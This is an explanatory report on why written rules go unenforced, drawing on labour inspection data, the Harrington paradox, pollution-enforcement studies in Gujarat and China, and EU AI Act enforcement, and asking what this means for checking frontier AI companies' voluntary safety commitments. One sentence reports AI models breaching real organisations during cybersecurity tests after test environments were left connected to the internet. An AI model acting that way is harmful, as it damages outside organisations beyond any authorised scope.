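# Why national standards go unenforced, and what that means for checking companies' voluntary commitments

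## Written rules, enforcement and company promises

Many countries have laws on labour, pollution and personal data that are stricter on paper than in practice. A written standard is a rule set out in a law, a regulation or an official code. The enforcement gap is the difference between what a written standard requires and what firms do when nobody enforces it. For example, an employer may keep factory staff at work past the legal limit in a district that no labour inspector visits.

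Governments leave rules unenforced for several reasons. Some lack enforcement capacity, meaning the staff, money, expertise, information and legal powers to detect and punish breaches. Some need the regulated firms for jobs, tax, investment or essential services, which is known as economic dependence. Others worry that strict enforcement will send investment or export orders to a rival country. When a government could enforce a rule but chooses not to, this is usually called forbearance.

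Artificial intelligence adds a complication because, for the most advanced systems, governments have relied heavily on companies' promises about their own conduct. Understanding how an ordinary law is put into practice, and where that process stalls, helps in judging what such promises are worth.

### From text to practice

Making and enforcing a rule involves six steps. A legislature adopts the rule, a government names an authority to apply it, and the authority inspects firms, finds a breach and imposes a sanction, which the firm may appeal. The European Union's AI Act, the first broad legal framework for artificial intelligence, is a good case to follow because its deadlines are public and several have already slipped.

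An EU regulation applies directly, but each member state must write an EU directive into its national law. In September 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened proceedings against nearly all member states for missing deadlines to adopt directives on energy, pollution and human trafficking. According to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026), 18 countries received letters over one set of electricity rules alone, and governments had two months to respond.

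The AI Act is a regulation, so member states did not have to transpose it into national law. They still had to name national authorities and lay down penalties by 2 August 2025, according to Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026). A month after that deadline, *Portugal is not alone* (2025), in ECO News, counted seven of the 27 states with a supervisor in place. Fifteen months after the deadline, sixteen states were still late, according to *Ευρώπη* (2026), in the Greek business outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had chosen nobody, and the other ten had only provisional decisions awaiting formal approval. The delay has little effect on the largest AI companies, because the Commission's own AI Office supervises their general-purpose models, but it matters for the many other AI systems that national authorities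 are supposed to supervise.

A rule can also stall because nobody has settled what compliance requires. eTrade for all, a UN-led digital trade initiative, reported that the two bodies writing technical standards for "high-risk" AI systems missed their 2025 deadline. The Commission then missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside products that other EU rules already cover, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

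Inspection requires staff, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. The office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two batches. One concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself, order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

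The missing summaries are easier to detect, since anyone can see online that a company has not published one. But the evidence of whether a developer guards its models against theft, or tests them as thoroughly as it claims, is mainly in its own records.

Regulators therefore rely on tips to find breaches, and the tips they receive depend on how the reporting channels are designed. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels. The general complaints form requires the sender's identity and excludes the duties on general-purpose models. An anonymous inbox takes reports from people with a professional connection to a provider, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff. The third channel is for companies that build products on another company's model. A member of the public who suspects that a leading developer skipped a risk assessment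 cannot use the complaints form to report it, but an employee or a business customer can use one of the other channels.

Companies also disclose some of their own failures. On 30 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration left the test environments connected to the internet. By late November, the Commission was questioning Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

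The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, if it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system until its operator can prove compliance might hurt more than a fine. Enforcement can still fail at this stage if the regulator settles for a warning or sets a fine that costs the firm less than compliance would.

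The firm can then challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Appeals protect companies from arbitrary officials but also let a well-funded company delay the penalty for a breach, sometimes for years. Enforcement against general-purpose models is too recent for anyone to know how appeals will work under the AI Act.

Stalls at the early steps leave visible signs, such as a missed deadline or a blank in the Commission's list of authorities. Later stalls are harder to see because an inspection that never happens produces no report. From outside, an industry that no inspector has visited can look much like one that obeys the rules.

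### Law, code and promise

The three instruments in use for AI are binding law, official codes and voluntary commitments. A public body issues or endorses an official code, and firms may choose to sign it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required the company to make. The three differ most in who has the right to demand evidence.

| Instrument | Who can check | What follows a breach |
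|---|---|---|
| Binding law | A regulator with legal powers to demand documents and examine products | Orders, restrictions and fines, subject to appeal |
| Official code with a law behind it | The same regulator, when it checks the underlying law | The firm loses its agreed way of showing compliance and must show it by other means; the legal duty remains |
| Company's own promise | Nobody by right; outsiders depend largely on what the company shows them | Bad publicity, and possibly a case for deceiving the public |

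When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission published a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed its code on labelling AI-generated content. Signing is voluntary, but the law requires labelling whether or not an organisation has signed. Help Net Security describes the signature as a documented way to demonstrate compliance. A code without a legal duty behind it would be closer to a promise that many firms make together.

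Company promises can also have some legal force. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, raised the possibility that the FTC might use this power over AI promises. The legal commentary *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary* makes the case more firmly. The FTC looks at the overall message an ordinary consumer would take away, so vague drafting is a poor defence, and the agency has brought hundreds of cases over privacy policies on that basis. The commentary concedes that most of the privacy cases ended in settlements and that company promises do not replace legislation. The legal backing for a private promise also depends on a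 public regulator, since the FTC has to learn that a company broke its word, find the staff for a case and want to bring it.

### What the AI companies promised

The most important promises come from frontier AI developers, the companies that build frontier AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The governments and companies behind the 2024 Seoul commitments defined "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Because this definition is relative, a company that stops improving its models can fall outside it as others advance.

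The first joint promises came on 21 July 2023, when President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. American legislators were then still gathering information and, in the view of Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, not close to a national AI law. The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The companies undertook to:

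1. test their models through internal and external "red-teaming", in which people attack a system to find its dangers;
2. work toward sharing information on risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images;
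6. publish reports on what their models can do and where they fail;
7. prioritise research on risks to society;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

In the earlier version, commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", whose examples included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, these commitments did not apply to a new model that only equalled GPT-4. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (September 2023) changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced one, which brought in companies behind the leaders. It also added qualifiers. Red-teamers were to consider biological or cyber risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and information sharing had to be consistent with contractual obligations.

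By October, fifteen companies had signed. The administration presented the promises as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Neither version specifies whose regulations would count. An executive order followed on 30 October. The White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explained that the order would require developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

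Ee and O'Brien's early commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted that the labelling promise did not cover text. The companies had also not explained how they would decide whether to release a model's weights for anyone to download, or how a bad red-teaming result would affect a launch. A company could therefore run every test it had promised, find something alarming and still release the model without breaking its commitments.

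The Seoul commitments dealt with that last gap. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, had agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework sets out how an AI developer will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Each company would set thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable, check whether its models cross them, and, in the extreme, undertake "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risk back below the threshold.

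The signatories kept considerable discretion. They set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate". They could withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the agreement in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

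A few companies had written such documents before Seoul, the first in September 2023. Many more followed around the Paris summit of February 2025, when Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai also joined the signatories, as MLex (2025) reported. By December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

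In most frameworks, the developer picks a danger, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes the level of ability at which that danger becomes serious. It tests its models against that level. If a model reaches it, the developer tightens security around the weights and adds safeguards before release, holding the model back until they are ready. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve documents, conditions for halting deployment in nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and provisions for updating the policy in all twelve. The company writes the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and can revise the document, whereas with a law, the legislature, the regulator and the courts divide that work. Some legislators have begun to intervene. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply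 with a framework of this kind.

Verification means that an outsider establishes whether a company kept its promise, using evidence the company does not control. It has no settled place in this arrangement. Governments have often accepted promises when they had no law, or had one they could not yet apply. Ee and O'Brien wondered in 2023 whether the White House commitments would become a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it. It is unclear whether weak enforcement of public rules weakens private promises as well. A promise may be worth most where the state is weakest, because it is the only constraint on offer. Or it may fail for the same reasons the law does, because whoever checks it needs the information, staff and political backing that the regulator lacked.

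## The gap between law and practice, and how it is measured

The enforcement gap is the part of non-compliance that better enforcement would remove. Suppose that 40 of every 100 employers in a country pay less than the legal minimum wage, and that regular inspections and real fines would reduce the number to 10. The enforcement gap is then 30 of every 100 employers. The other 10 break the law for reasons that ordinary enforcement does not address.

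Nobody can observe the 10, because it is the figure the country would have if its laws were better enforced. Researchers instead measure the strictness of the law, the number of workers who don't get what they are legally entitled to, or the effort the state puts into inspection. Any of these measures can be misleading on its own.

The same gap between law and practice can arise because politicians choose not to enforce a law (forbearance) or because the state lacks the means to enforce it. *Weberian Civil Service and Labor Enforcement* (Dewey and Ronconi, 2023) treats these as separate problems. A bigger inspection budget would do little to persuade politicians who prefer not to use it.

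### Shortfalls that look like enforcement gaps

Sometimes the law itself is weak. The Norwegian economist Telle points out in *The threat of regulatory environmental inspection* that an earlier study of Chinese polluters covered a setting where exceeding the emission caps was not illegal. More inspectors could not have enforced those caps, because factories had no legal duty to meet them.

When a law is vague, nobody can tell how far a firm falls short of it. Inspectors applying the EU's AI Act would have had this problem while the guidance on high-risk systems was overdue.

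Firms can also lawfully arrange their affairs so that a strict rule no longer applies to them. In Peru, where labour rules vary with firm size, a study found that inspections had no effect on compliance. According to Ronconi and Raphael (2024), in *Measuring Effective Labor Regulation in the Less Developed World*, this is probably because firms can cut staff to drop into a size category with lighter rules and lower fines. Tougher enforcement gives them more reason to do so.

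Finally, some firms break the law even though the authorities actively enforce it. An employer may risk being caught, or may not know the rule. This case is hard to tell apart from an enforcement gap. Ronconi and Raphael cite a South African study that found no effect of enforcement on minimum-wage compliance. Employers there may be unusually stubborn, or inspectors may not have visited or punished anyone, in which case the state was not really enforcing the rule.

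### The Harrington paradox

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why American firms complied with environmental regulations much of the time, even though the expected fine for a violation was small next to the cost of compliance. Inspectors came rarely, and when they found a violation they seldom fined the firm. Economists call this the Harrington paradox.

A rule has no enforcement gap if firms do what it requires, even with few inspectors. Low inspection figures are therefore a reason to suspect a gap, but confirming one requires checking what firms do.

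According to *The Harrington Paradox Squared*, a later paper, Harrington showed that the pattern makes sense if the regulator treats firms according to their past record. In his model, firms with a clean record face few inspections and mild treatment. A firm caught breaking the rules moves to a watch list, with closer scrutiny and heavier penalties. It can get off the list by complying, which gives it a reason to comply beyond avoiding the fine, so a modest fine deters more than its size suggests. Some firms will break the rules while their record is clean and comply while they are on the watch list. The regulator therefore gets a fair amount of compliance from few inspections and few fines.

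*Regulatory dealing revisiting the Harrington paradox* offers a rival explanation, that the regulator tolerates some breaches in return for better compliance elsewhere. Tolerance by the US Environmental Protection Agency could then be a sensible strategy in a difficult job and would not prove that industry had captured the agency. The tolerated breaches are still an enforcement gap, even if compliance improves elsewhere.

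Rare fines may also deter firms that are never fined. Shimshack and Ward (2002) studied effluent violations, which are discharges of more pollution than the rules allow. Fines reduced violations by the fined firm and by other firms under the same regulator. Milder actions had much less effect, and additional inspections had only a weak effect. A regulator that conspicuously fines a few firms could therefore look inactive in the statistics but still deter most firms.

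The main objection is that the paradox may be partly an illusion. Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, examined enforcement data from Norway, where the regulator inspected firms less than once a year and seldom fined the violators it detected. Serious violations still seemed relatively rare, as Harrington would have expected. But the puzzle mostly disappeared when Nyborg and Telle separated minor violations from serious ones. The regulator was lax about minor violations, which were common, but credibly threatened to punish serious ones, which were less common, so firms were responding to incentives much as standard theory predicts.

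*A dissolving paradox*, an earlier version of the paper, allowed that the finding might apply only to Norway, but argued that researchers had never documented the paradox well. Either way, a single compliance rate for a whole body of law can hide differences between kinds of breach. Norway had an enforcement gap for small breaches and apparently little or none for large ones.

### A rule that firms meet only on the test

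A second hard case is a product that passes the official test but fails in ordinary use. Whether this counts as an enforcement gap depends on what the written standard requires. If the law requires only that a car pass a laboratory test, a car that passes and then pollutes on the road is legal. The standard is weak, and a manufacturer can lawfully game it by tuning the engine for the test. If the law also covers normal driving, or bans devices that recognise the test, like those used in the diesel emissions cheating of the 2010s, the same car is illegal. There is then an enforcement gap to the extent that the authorities could have caught and punished the manufacturer but did not.

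Official records will look the same in all of these situations until somebody tests the car on the road. Compliance figures cover only what inspectors check. Telle makes a related point about Norway, where the regulator monitored both emission caps and what he calls institutional requirements, but seemed to put more weight on the requirements. Firms may therefore have had weaker incentives to stay under the caps, and a plant could do well at inspection without being especially clean.

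### Comparing countries by their laws

Comparisons of labour regulation across many countries long relied on legal texts, because enforcement data are mostly unavailable. In the most influential of these, *The Regulation of Labor*, Botero, Djankov and colleagues (2004) scored 85 countries on their laws as they stood in 1997, covering employment contracts, relations between unions and employers, and social security. Higher scores meant more legal protection for workers. To make the laws comparable, they asked how each country would treat the same imaginary employee, a man in a full-time, non-executive job with 20 years at one firm (NBER summary of *The Regulation of Labor*, 2004).

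Two findings by Botero and colleagues shaped later debate. The first was that countries with heavier labour regulation had lower labour force participation and higher unemployment, especially among the young. The second was that a country's legal tradition explained more of the variation in its rules than its politics did. Countries whose legal systems descend from French civil law, often through colonisation, regulated labour much more heavily than countries with English common law.

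They wrote, "We cannot measure enforcement directly," and used only a rough control for its quality. They argued that formal rules matter anyway, citing evidence that courts in Spain and France ruled for workers more often than courts in the United States and Canada. If that held generally, enforcement would widen the difference between civil-law and common-law countries. But the evidence came from a few rich countries, and most of the 85 countries studied were not like Spain or France.

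### Counting inspectors

Kanbur and Ronconi (2018), in *Enforcement matters*, compiled their own figures on labour inspection because the International Labour Organization (ILO) statistical database then covered it in only 53 countries. They drew on government websites and on reports by the ILO and two US government departments. They counted as a labour inspector any public official responsible for enforcing rules on wages, safety, hours, child employment and similar matters. Their data covered the number of inspectors in 197 countries and territories and the number of inspections in 131, mostly for 2000 to 2012, and they divided both numbers by the size of the labour force.

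Kanbur and Ronconi report in their summary that average figures were highest for countries in Europe and in the Middle East and North Africa, and lowest for those in sub-Saharan Africa and in Central and South Asia.

They also recorded the legal penalties in 187 countries for a standard offence, in which a first-time offender pays one employee 20% below the minimum wage for a month. Fines tended to be higher in richer regions. Almost one in four countries allowed prison sentences, and average prison terms ranged from practically zero in Europe to more than four months in sub-Saharan Africa, one of the regions with the fewest inspectors relative to its workforce.

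Kanbur and Ronconi ranked countries by the strictness of their employment law and by an enforcement index based on inspectors and fines. Stricter countries tended to enforce less, though there were many exceptions. For each place a country ranked higher on strictness, it ranked on average 0.53 places lower on enforcement. If both rankings cover the same countries, this slope means that strictness accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation in enforcement rank.

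The result undermines comparisons that rely on legal texts alone. Kanbur and Ronconi ask whether the state really intervenes more in the labour market in Venezuela or Angola, which have protective laws but very little enforcement, than in Canada or New Zealand. When they added a measure of enforcement to Botero and colleagues' regressions, the harmful effects of labour regulation tended to disappear. The theory about legal traditions also needed revising. Former colonies of France, Spain and other continental powers did have stricter labour codes than former British colonies, as Botero and colleagues had found, but they enforced them less.

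Kanbur and Ronconi did not prove that strict labour law is harmless. An effect that disappears when researchers add a variable may not exist, or it may be too small or too noisy to detect. They had better information about the state's enforcement effort than anyone before them, but one component of their index, the fine for a violation, still comes from the statute book.

### Enforcement in poorer countries

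Ronconi and Raphael used the same dataset in their review of research on low- and middle-income countries. They grouped the figures by national income:

| Countries | Inspectors per 100,000 workers | Inspections a year per 100,000 workers | Typical fine in law for a minimum-wage violation (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 1.25 | 10.3 | 128 |
| Lower-middle-income | 5.38 | 372.2 | 264 |
| Upper-middle-income | 9.84 | 623.9 | 1,360 |
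| High-income | 12.23 | 1,378.0 | 2,194 |

Per worker, high-income countries have about ten times as many inspectors as low-income countries and carry out more than 130 times as many inspections. Dividing inspections by inspectors gives about 113 inspections a year for each inspector in high-income countries and about 8 in low-income ones. The calculation is rough because fewer countries report inspections than inspectors, but such a large difference suggests that many inspectors in the poorest countries rarely visit a workplace.

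Ronconi and Raphael also say that workers in poorer countries trust the courts less, but their figures offer little support for this. They subtract the percentage of workers with no confidence in the courts from the percentage with a good deal of it, and get 35.4 for low-income countries and 36.9 for high-income ones. Only the upper-middle-income group stands out, at 26.9.

On conduct, as opposed to effort, the ILO estimates that in 2019 employers paid no social security contributions for 71.6% of employees in low-income countries and 51.2% in middle-income countries. Part of this shortfall would remain under better enforcement, so the figures are roughly an upper limit on the gap.

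The review's most useful evidence is on how much compliance changes with enforcement. Ronconi compared Argentine provinces between 1995 and 2002 and found that compliance fell where inspections fell. Almeida and Carneiro compared Brazilian cities at different distances from the nearest inspection office, reasoning that distance affects how often inspectors visit but has little to do with how honest local employers are. They also found that more inspections brought more compliance. In Costa Rica, a public campaign for the minimum wage raised compliance. The studies of Peru and South Africa did not find this pattern.

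It is less clear whether enforcement leads to job losses. Ronconi and Raphael give the most weight to a California study that compared 400 randomly inspected firms with 400 eligible firms that were not selected. Safety improved at the inspected firms, with no detectable loss of jobs. However, that result may not hold in much poorer countries such as Burkina Faso. The journal version of the review, *Measuring Effective Labour Regulation in the Less Developed World* (Ronconi and Raphael, 2026), describes the effects on employment as "more controversial" than the effects on compliance.

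### What inspector counts miss

The number of inspectors does not show which workplaces they visit. In Burkina Faso, the workplaces that inspectors visited had an average of 21.5 employees, while most establishments have between two and five. *The Enforcement of Labor Law in the Developing World* (2012), which covers 72 developing countries, also finds that larger firms receive more inspections. Unions may add to this pattern, since inspectors in Latin America are 30% more likely to visit a unionised firm than a non-unionised one, even among registered firms. Workers in small, unregistered businesses, where violations are most common, seldom see an inspector. In Asia, Africa and Latin America, one in four owners of such businesses gives inspections as a reason for not registering.

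A count also doesn't show what happens when an inspector finds a violation. In IZA World of Labor's *Enforcement of labor regulations in developing countries*, Ronconi writes that very little is known about how many fines labour agencies in the developing world impose, or whether anyone collects them. Information about bribery is equally scarce. Inspectors in Cambodia and the Philippines have told interviewers that corruption is widespread, while two scholars of Latin America think it is less common there than people generally believe.

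Inspectors also differ in training, equipment and duties. One country may have them enforce rules on wages, safety and social security, and another only some of these. Kanbur and Ronconi tried to adjust for this by calculating the number of inspectors per worker and per regulation. That helps, but a country that adds rules to its labour code then scores lower even if it keeps all its inspectors.

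Kanbur and Ronconi's definition of an inspector also leaves out everyone else who helps enforce the law. Workers can sue, and unions can report abuses or press an agency to act. In some Argentine provinces, inspectors with little independence from politicians achieved more when they worked with unions, which shared resources with them. Two countries with the same number of inspectors could therefore have quite different enforcement gaps.

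### Why strict laws may not cause lax enforcement

Kanbur and Ronconi's correlation does not by itself show that governments pass laws too demanding to apply and then give up on enforcing them, though this may happen. Basu and colleagues, whom Kanbur and Ronconi cite, argue that a government can rationally pass a law and leave it unenforced when enforcement is expensive.

But weak enforcement could also lead to strict laws. A legislature may find it easy to vote for generous protections because it knows that nobody will apply them. Ronconi and Raphael suggest that a government might please workers with a strict law and employers with fewer inspections, since voters notice the law but mainly employers notice the inspections. In that case the strict law and the lax enforcement are part of one political decision, and neither causes the other.

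A third factor could also produce both protective laws and low enforcement. Former French colonies in West Africa inherited protective labour codes and have extremely low enforcement, but poverty or a weak civil service might explain the low enforcement even if the codes had no effect on it. Dewey and Ronconi found that countries with a professional civil service, protected from political interference, enforce labour law more. They tried to isolate the effect of the civil service by using wars and legal origin to predict its quality. That approach works only if wars and legal origin affect enforcement solely through the civil service, and legal origin might also affect it by shaping the labour code.

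Researchers could follow the same countries over time to see whether enforcement drops after a law becomes stricter, but Ronconi and Raphael found very little research of this kind. Until there is more, a government cannot be sure from the correlation that relaxing a labour code would improve enforcement of the remaining rules.

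## Enforcement capacity: what a regulator needs in order to act

To close an enforcement gap, a regulator needs staff, expertise, information, legal powers and penalties it can use in practice. A shortage of any one can waste the others.

Staff are the easiest part of enforcement capacity to count. In the mid-1990s, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which enforces environmental rules in a heavily industrialised Indian state, had fewer than 150 technical officers to monitor more than 10,000 plants, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Fighting Pollution with Data* (2016). That is an average of more than 66 plants per officer.

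A regulator's officers need expertise to recognise a breach. To judge whether an AI developer tested a model properly, a regulator needs people who know how to test one, and the developers want to hire the same people.

Knowing where the breaches are can partly make up for a shortage of staff. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a 2017 conference paper, used machine learning to estimate which American workplaces become safer after an inspection. It concluded that the federal workplace-safety agency could avert 66% more injuries at the sites it inspects, at no extra cost, by choosing those sites differently. This is a prediction from past data, and the agency had not tested it.

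Legal powers let officials demand documents, enter premises and order changes. India's pollution regulators have strong powers under national law, which allows them to close highly polluting plants, cut off their utilities or make them install cleaner equipment, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments.

Drastic powers may be hard to use against ordinary breaches. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) lists the Gujarat board's possible responses to a violation. Only immediate closure orders and the disconnection of water or electricity cost a plant money directly, while letters, citations and closure notices do not. In 2008 the board took pollution readings at fewer than half of the 960 plants that researchers later studied, and about 85% of the plants it sampled had at least one reading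 above the limit. It issued roughly one closure order for every 13 plants. An official who finds a factory slightly over the limit may consider closure too harsh and know that a letter will achieve little.

### When breaking a rule pays

Economists often analyse enforcement with a condition that goes back to Gary Becker's work on crime. A firm profits from breaking a rule when *p* × *F* < *C*, where *p* is the chance of a sanction, *F* is what the sanction would cost the firm, and *C* is the cost of complying.

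A fine can fail to deter a company even if it is twenty times the cost of compliance. Suppose that complying with a rule would cost a company €30 million, and that the maximum fine for ignoring it is €600 million. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If the company has a 4% chance of receiving the maximum fine, breaking the rule costs it €24 million on average, €6 million less than complying. A company that cares only about money will break the rule until the chance of that fine passes 5%, where the average cost of breaking the rule equals the cost of complying.

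A breach has a 4% chance of leading to a fine that stands if the regulator inspects 40% of companies, inspectors notice half of the breaches there, officials fine a quarter of those, and 80% of fines survive an appeal (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8). If the regulator hired enough staff to inspect 80% of companies, the chance would rise to 8% and compliance would become the cheaper choice. The chance doubles only if the new inspectors find breaches as often as the old ones did and officials keep fining the same share of them.

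The basic condition leaves out several factors that can change the answer. A regulator may impose much less than the maximum fine, especially for a first breach. At a tenth of the maximum, the expected cost of breaking the rule drops to €2.4 million, and the chance of a fine would have to reach 50% before complying became cheaper.

Reputation gives companies another reason to comply. If a fine also drove away €200 million of business, the expected cost at a 4% chance of a fine would be €32 million, and the company would comply. Journalists or employees can also expose a breach that the regulator missed, so a company with a valuable name may have reason to comply even when it expects no inspection.

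It also matters whether compliance is a one-time or a yearly expense. If the €30 million pays for a filter that lasts for years, a company that refuses to buy it risks a fine every year, and a 4% annual chance adds up to about an 18.5% chance of at least one fine over five years. But if the company has to spend €30 million every year, as it might on testing each new product, it faces the same choice each year as in the original example.

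| Assumption (invented figures) | Cost of a sanction | Chance of a sanction | Expected cost of breach | Breach pays while the chance is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | €600m | 4% | €24m | 5% |
| A tenth of the maximum | €60m | 4% | €2.4m | 50% |
| Maximum fine and €200m of lost business | €800m | 4% | €32m | 3.75% |
| A tenth of the maximum and €200m of lost business | €260m | 4% | €10.4m | 11.5% |
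| Maximum fine, with a one-off compliance cost and five years of risk | €600m | 18.5% over five years | €111m | about 1% a year |

A regulator can also inspect known offenders more often, as in Harrington's watch-list model. The US Environmental Protection Agency does this with repeat air polluters, which it designates high-priority violators. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimated the gains from enforcing the rules this way. A watch list would add little in the invented example. If a fined company had to comply for five years, it would lose the €6 million a year it had been saving, or €30 million in all. A sanction would then cost it €630 million, and 4% of that is €25.2 million, still less than the cost of complying. A watch list deters more when the fine is small and the company saves a lot by breaking the rule, because the company then has more to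 lose by being listed.

The condition also assumes that managers know the odds. They probably judge the odds from what happens to other firms, which would explain why Shimshack and Ward found that a fine on one polluter reduced violations by others.

### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

One way to find out whether a regulator lacks means or will is to give it more means and see whether compliance improves. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that did this with the Gujarat board, covering 960 highly polluting plants in three districts. Half of the plants were assigned enough inspections to meet the government's prescribed minimum, and the researchers provided the resources for the extra visits. According to J-PAL, each of these plants was guaranteed a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each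 later quarter, or about three visits a year. The average plant had received about 1.2 the year before.

The researchers also required the board to assign the extra visits at random, so officials could not choose which plants received them. The officials who decided whether to act on an inspection report didn't know whether the plant was in the treatment group. The experiment therefore changed how many inspections there were and how the board allocated them, but not the later steps of enforcement.

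Inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. Shortly before the final survey, the researchers also had a letter sent to some plants reminding them of the emission limits. The letter had no significant effect on pollution or compliance, according to the supplement, so forgetfulness probably did not cause the violations.

Duflo and colleagues suspected that the extra inspections did little because they were badly targeted. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In Duflo and colleagues' simulations, an inspection the board chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one. Even so, the board had poor information about which plants were polluting, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

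Inspections may also have had little effect because they rarely led to further action. The estimates in the supplement imply that after a reading more than five times the legal limit, the board took no further action roughly 70% of the time. The board may have been lenient, sensibly reluctant to close a factory, or short of time to pursue the case. At one plant that the board did pursue, described in the supplement, it took more than nine months, four inspections and two closure orders before the board was satisfied.

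The experiment therefore rules out only the simplest version of the capacity explanation, in which a regulator with strong powers just needs more inspectors. Inspections may still be useful, since those the board chose itself seem to have worked much better than random ones. But the threefold difference comes from a model of how plants and officials behave, and depends on the model's assumptions.

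Uneven treatment of polluters is also weak evidence that officials are protecting some of them. Kang and Silveira studied water pollution in California, where the authorities had tightened enforcement. They estimated that similar violations received different punishments mainly because some firms faced higher compliance costs, rather than because officials favoured certain firms. They also calculated that removing officials' discretion over punishments would make enforcement more expensive and reduce compliance among the polluters whose violations do the most harm.

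### Automatic air monitors in China

In Gujarat, the regulator had trouble collecting good information. China's central government, by contrast, relied on local officials to report air pollution and suspected them of tampering with the readings. It introduced automatic monitoring as part of its "war on pollution".

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the switch to automatic monitoring to measure how far the old figures were wrong. Cities switched on different days. The researchers dated each switch from news reports and compared reported pollution just before and just after it. The air is unlikely to become much dirtier on the day a city changes its monitors, so a sudden jump in the figures points to a change in reporting.

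Reported levels of PM10, tiny airborne particles that people can inhale, rose by 35% immediately after monitoring was automated and stayed higher. *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, puts the average rise at 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre across 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities, and concludes that manipulation was widespread. The estimates showed a rise in more than 70% of the cities, and the increase was statistically significant in 33. New equipment can also give different readings from old equipment, so the jump may be a less exact measure of cheating. Residents seem to have believed the new figures, because online searches for face masks and air filters increased.

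Here the central government had the will to get accurate readings but not the means, because it depended on cities that had reasons to supply flattering ones. Better technology helped because local officials no longer controlled the readings. Extra inspectors might not have helped if they had worked for the same cities.

The improvement may not have lasted everywhere. In 2016 the government put the operation and maintenance of the monitors out to tender in twelve lots, each covering clusters of prefectures across the country. According to *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper, cities then obtained more favourable readings by offering the operators government procurement contracts. All the eligible bidders were large national suppliers of monitoring equipment, so an operator could hope to sell to the cities whose air it measured, which made it less independent.

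### Staffing the EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office also depends on the organisations it supervises for much of its evidence, but it has strong legal powers to demand it. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation.

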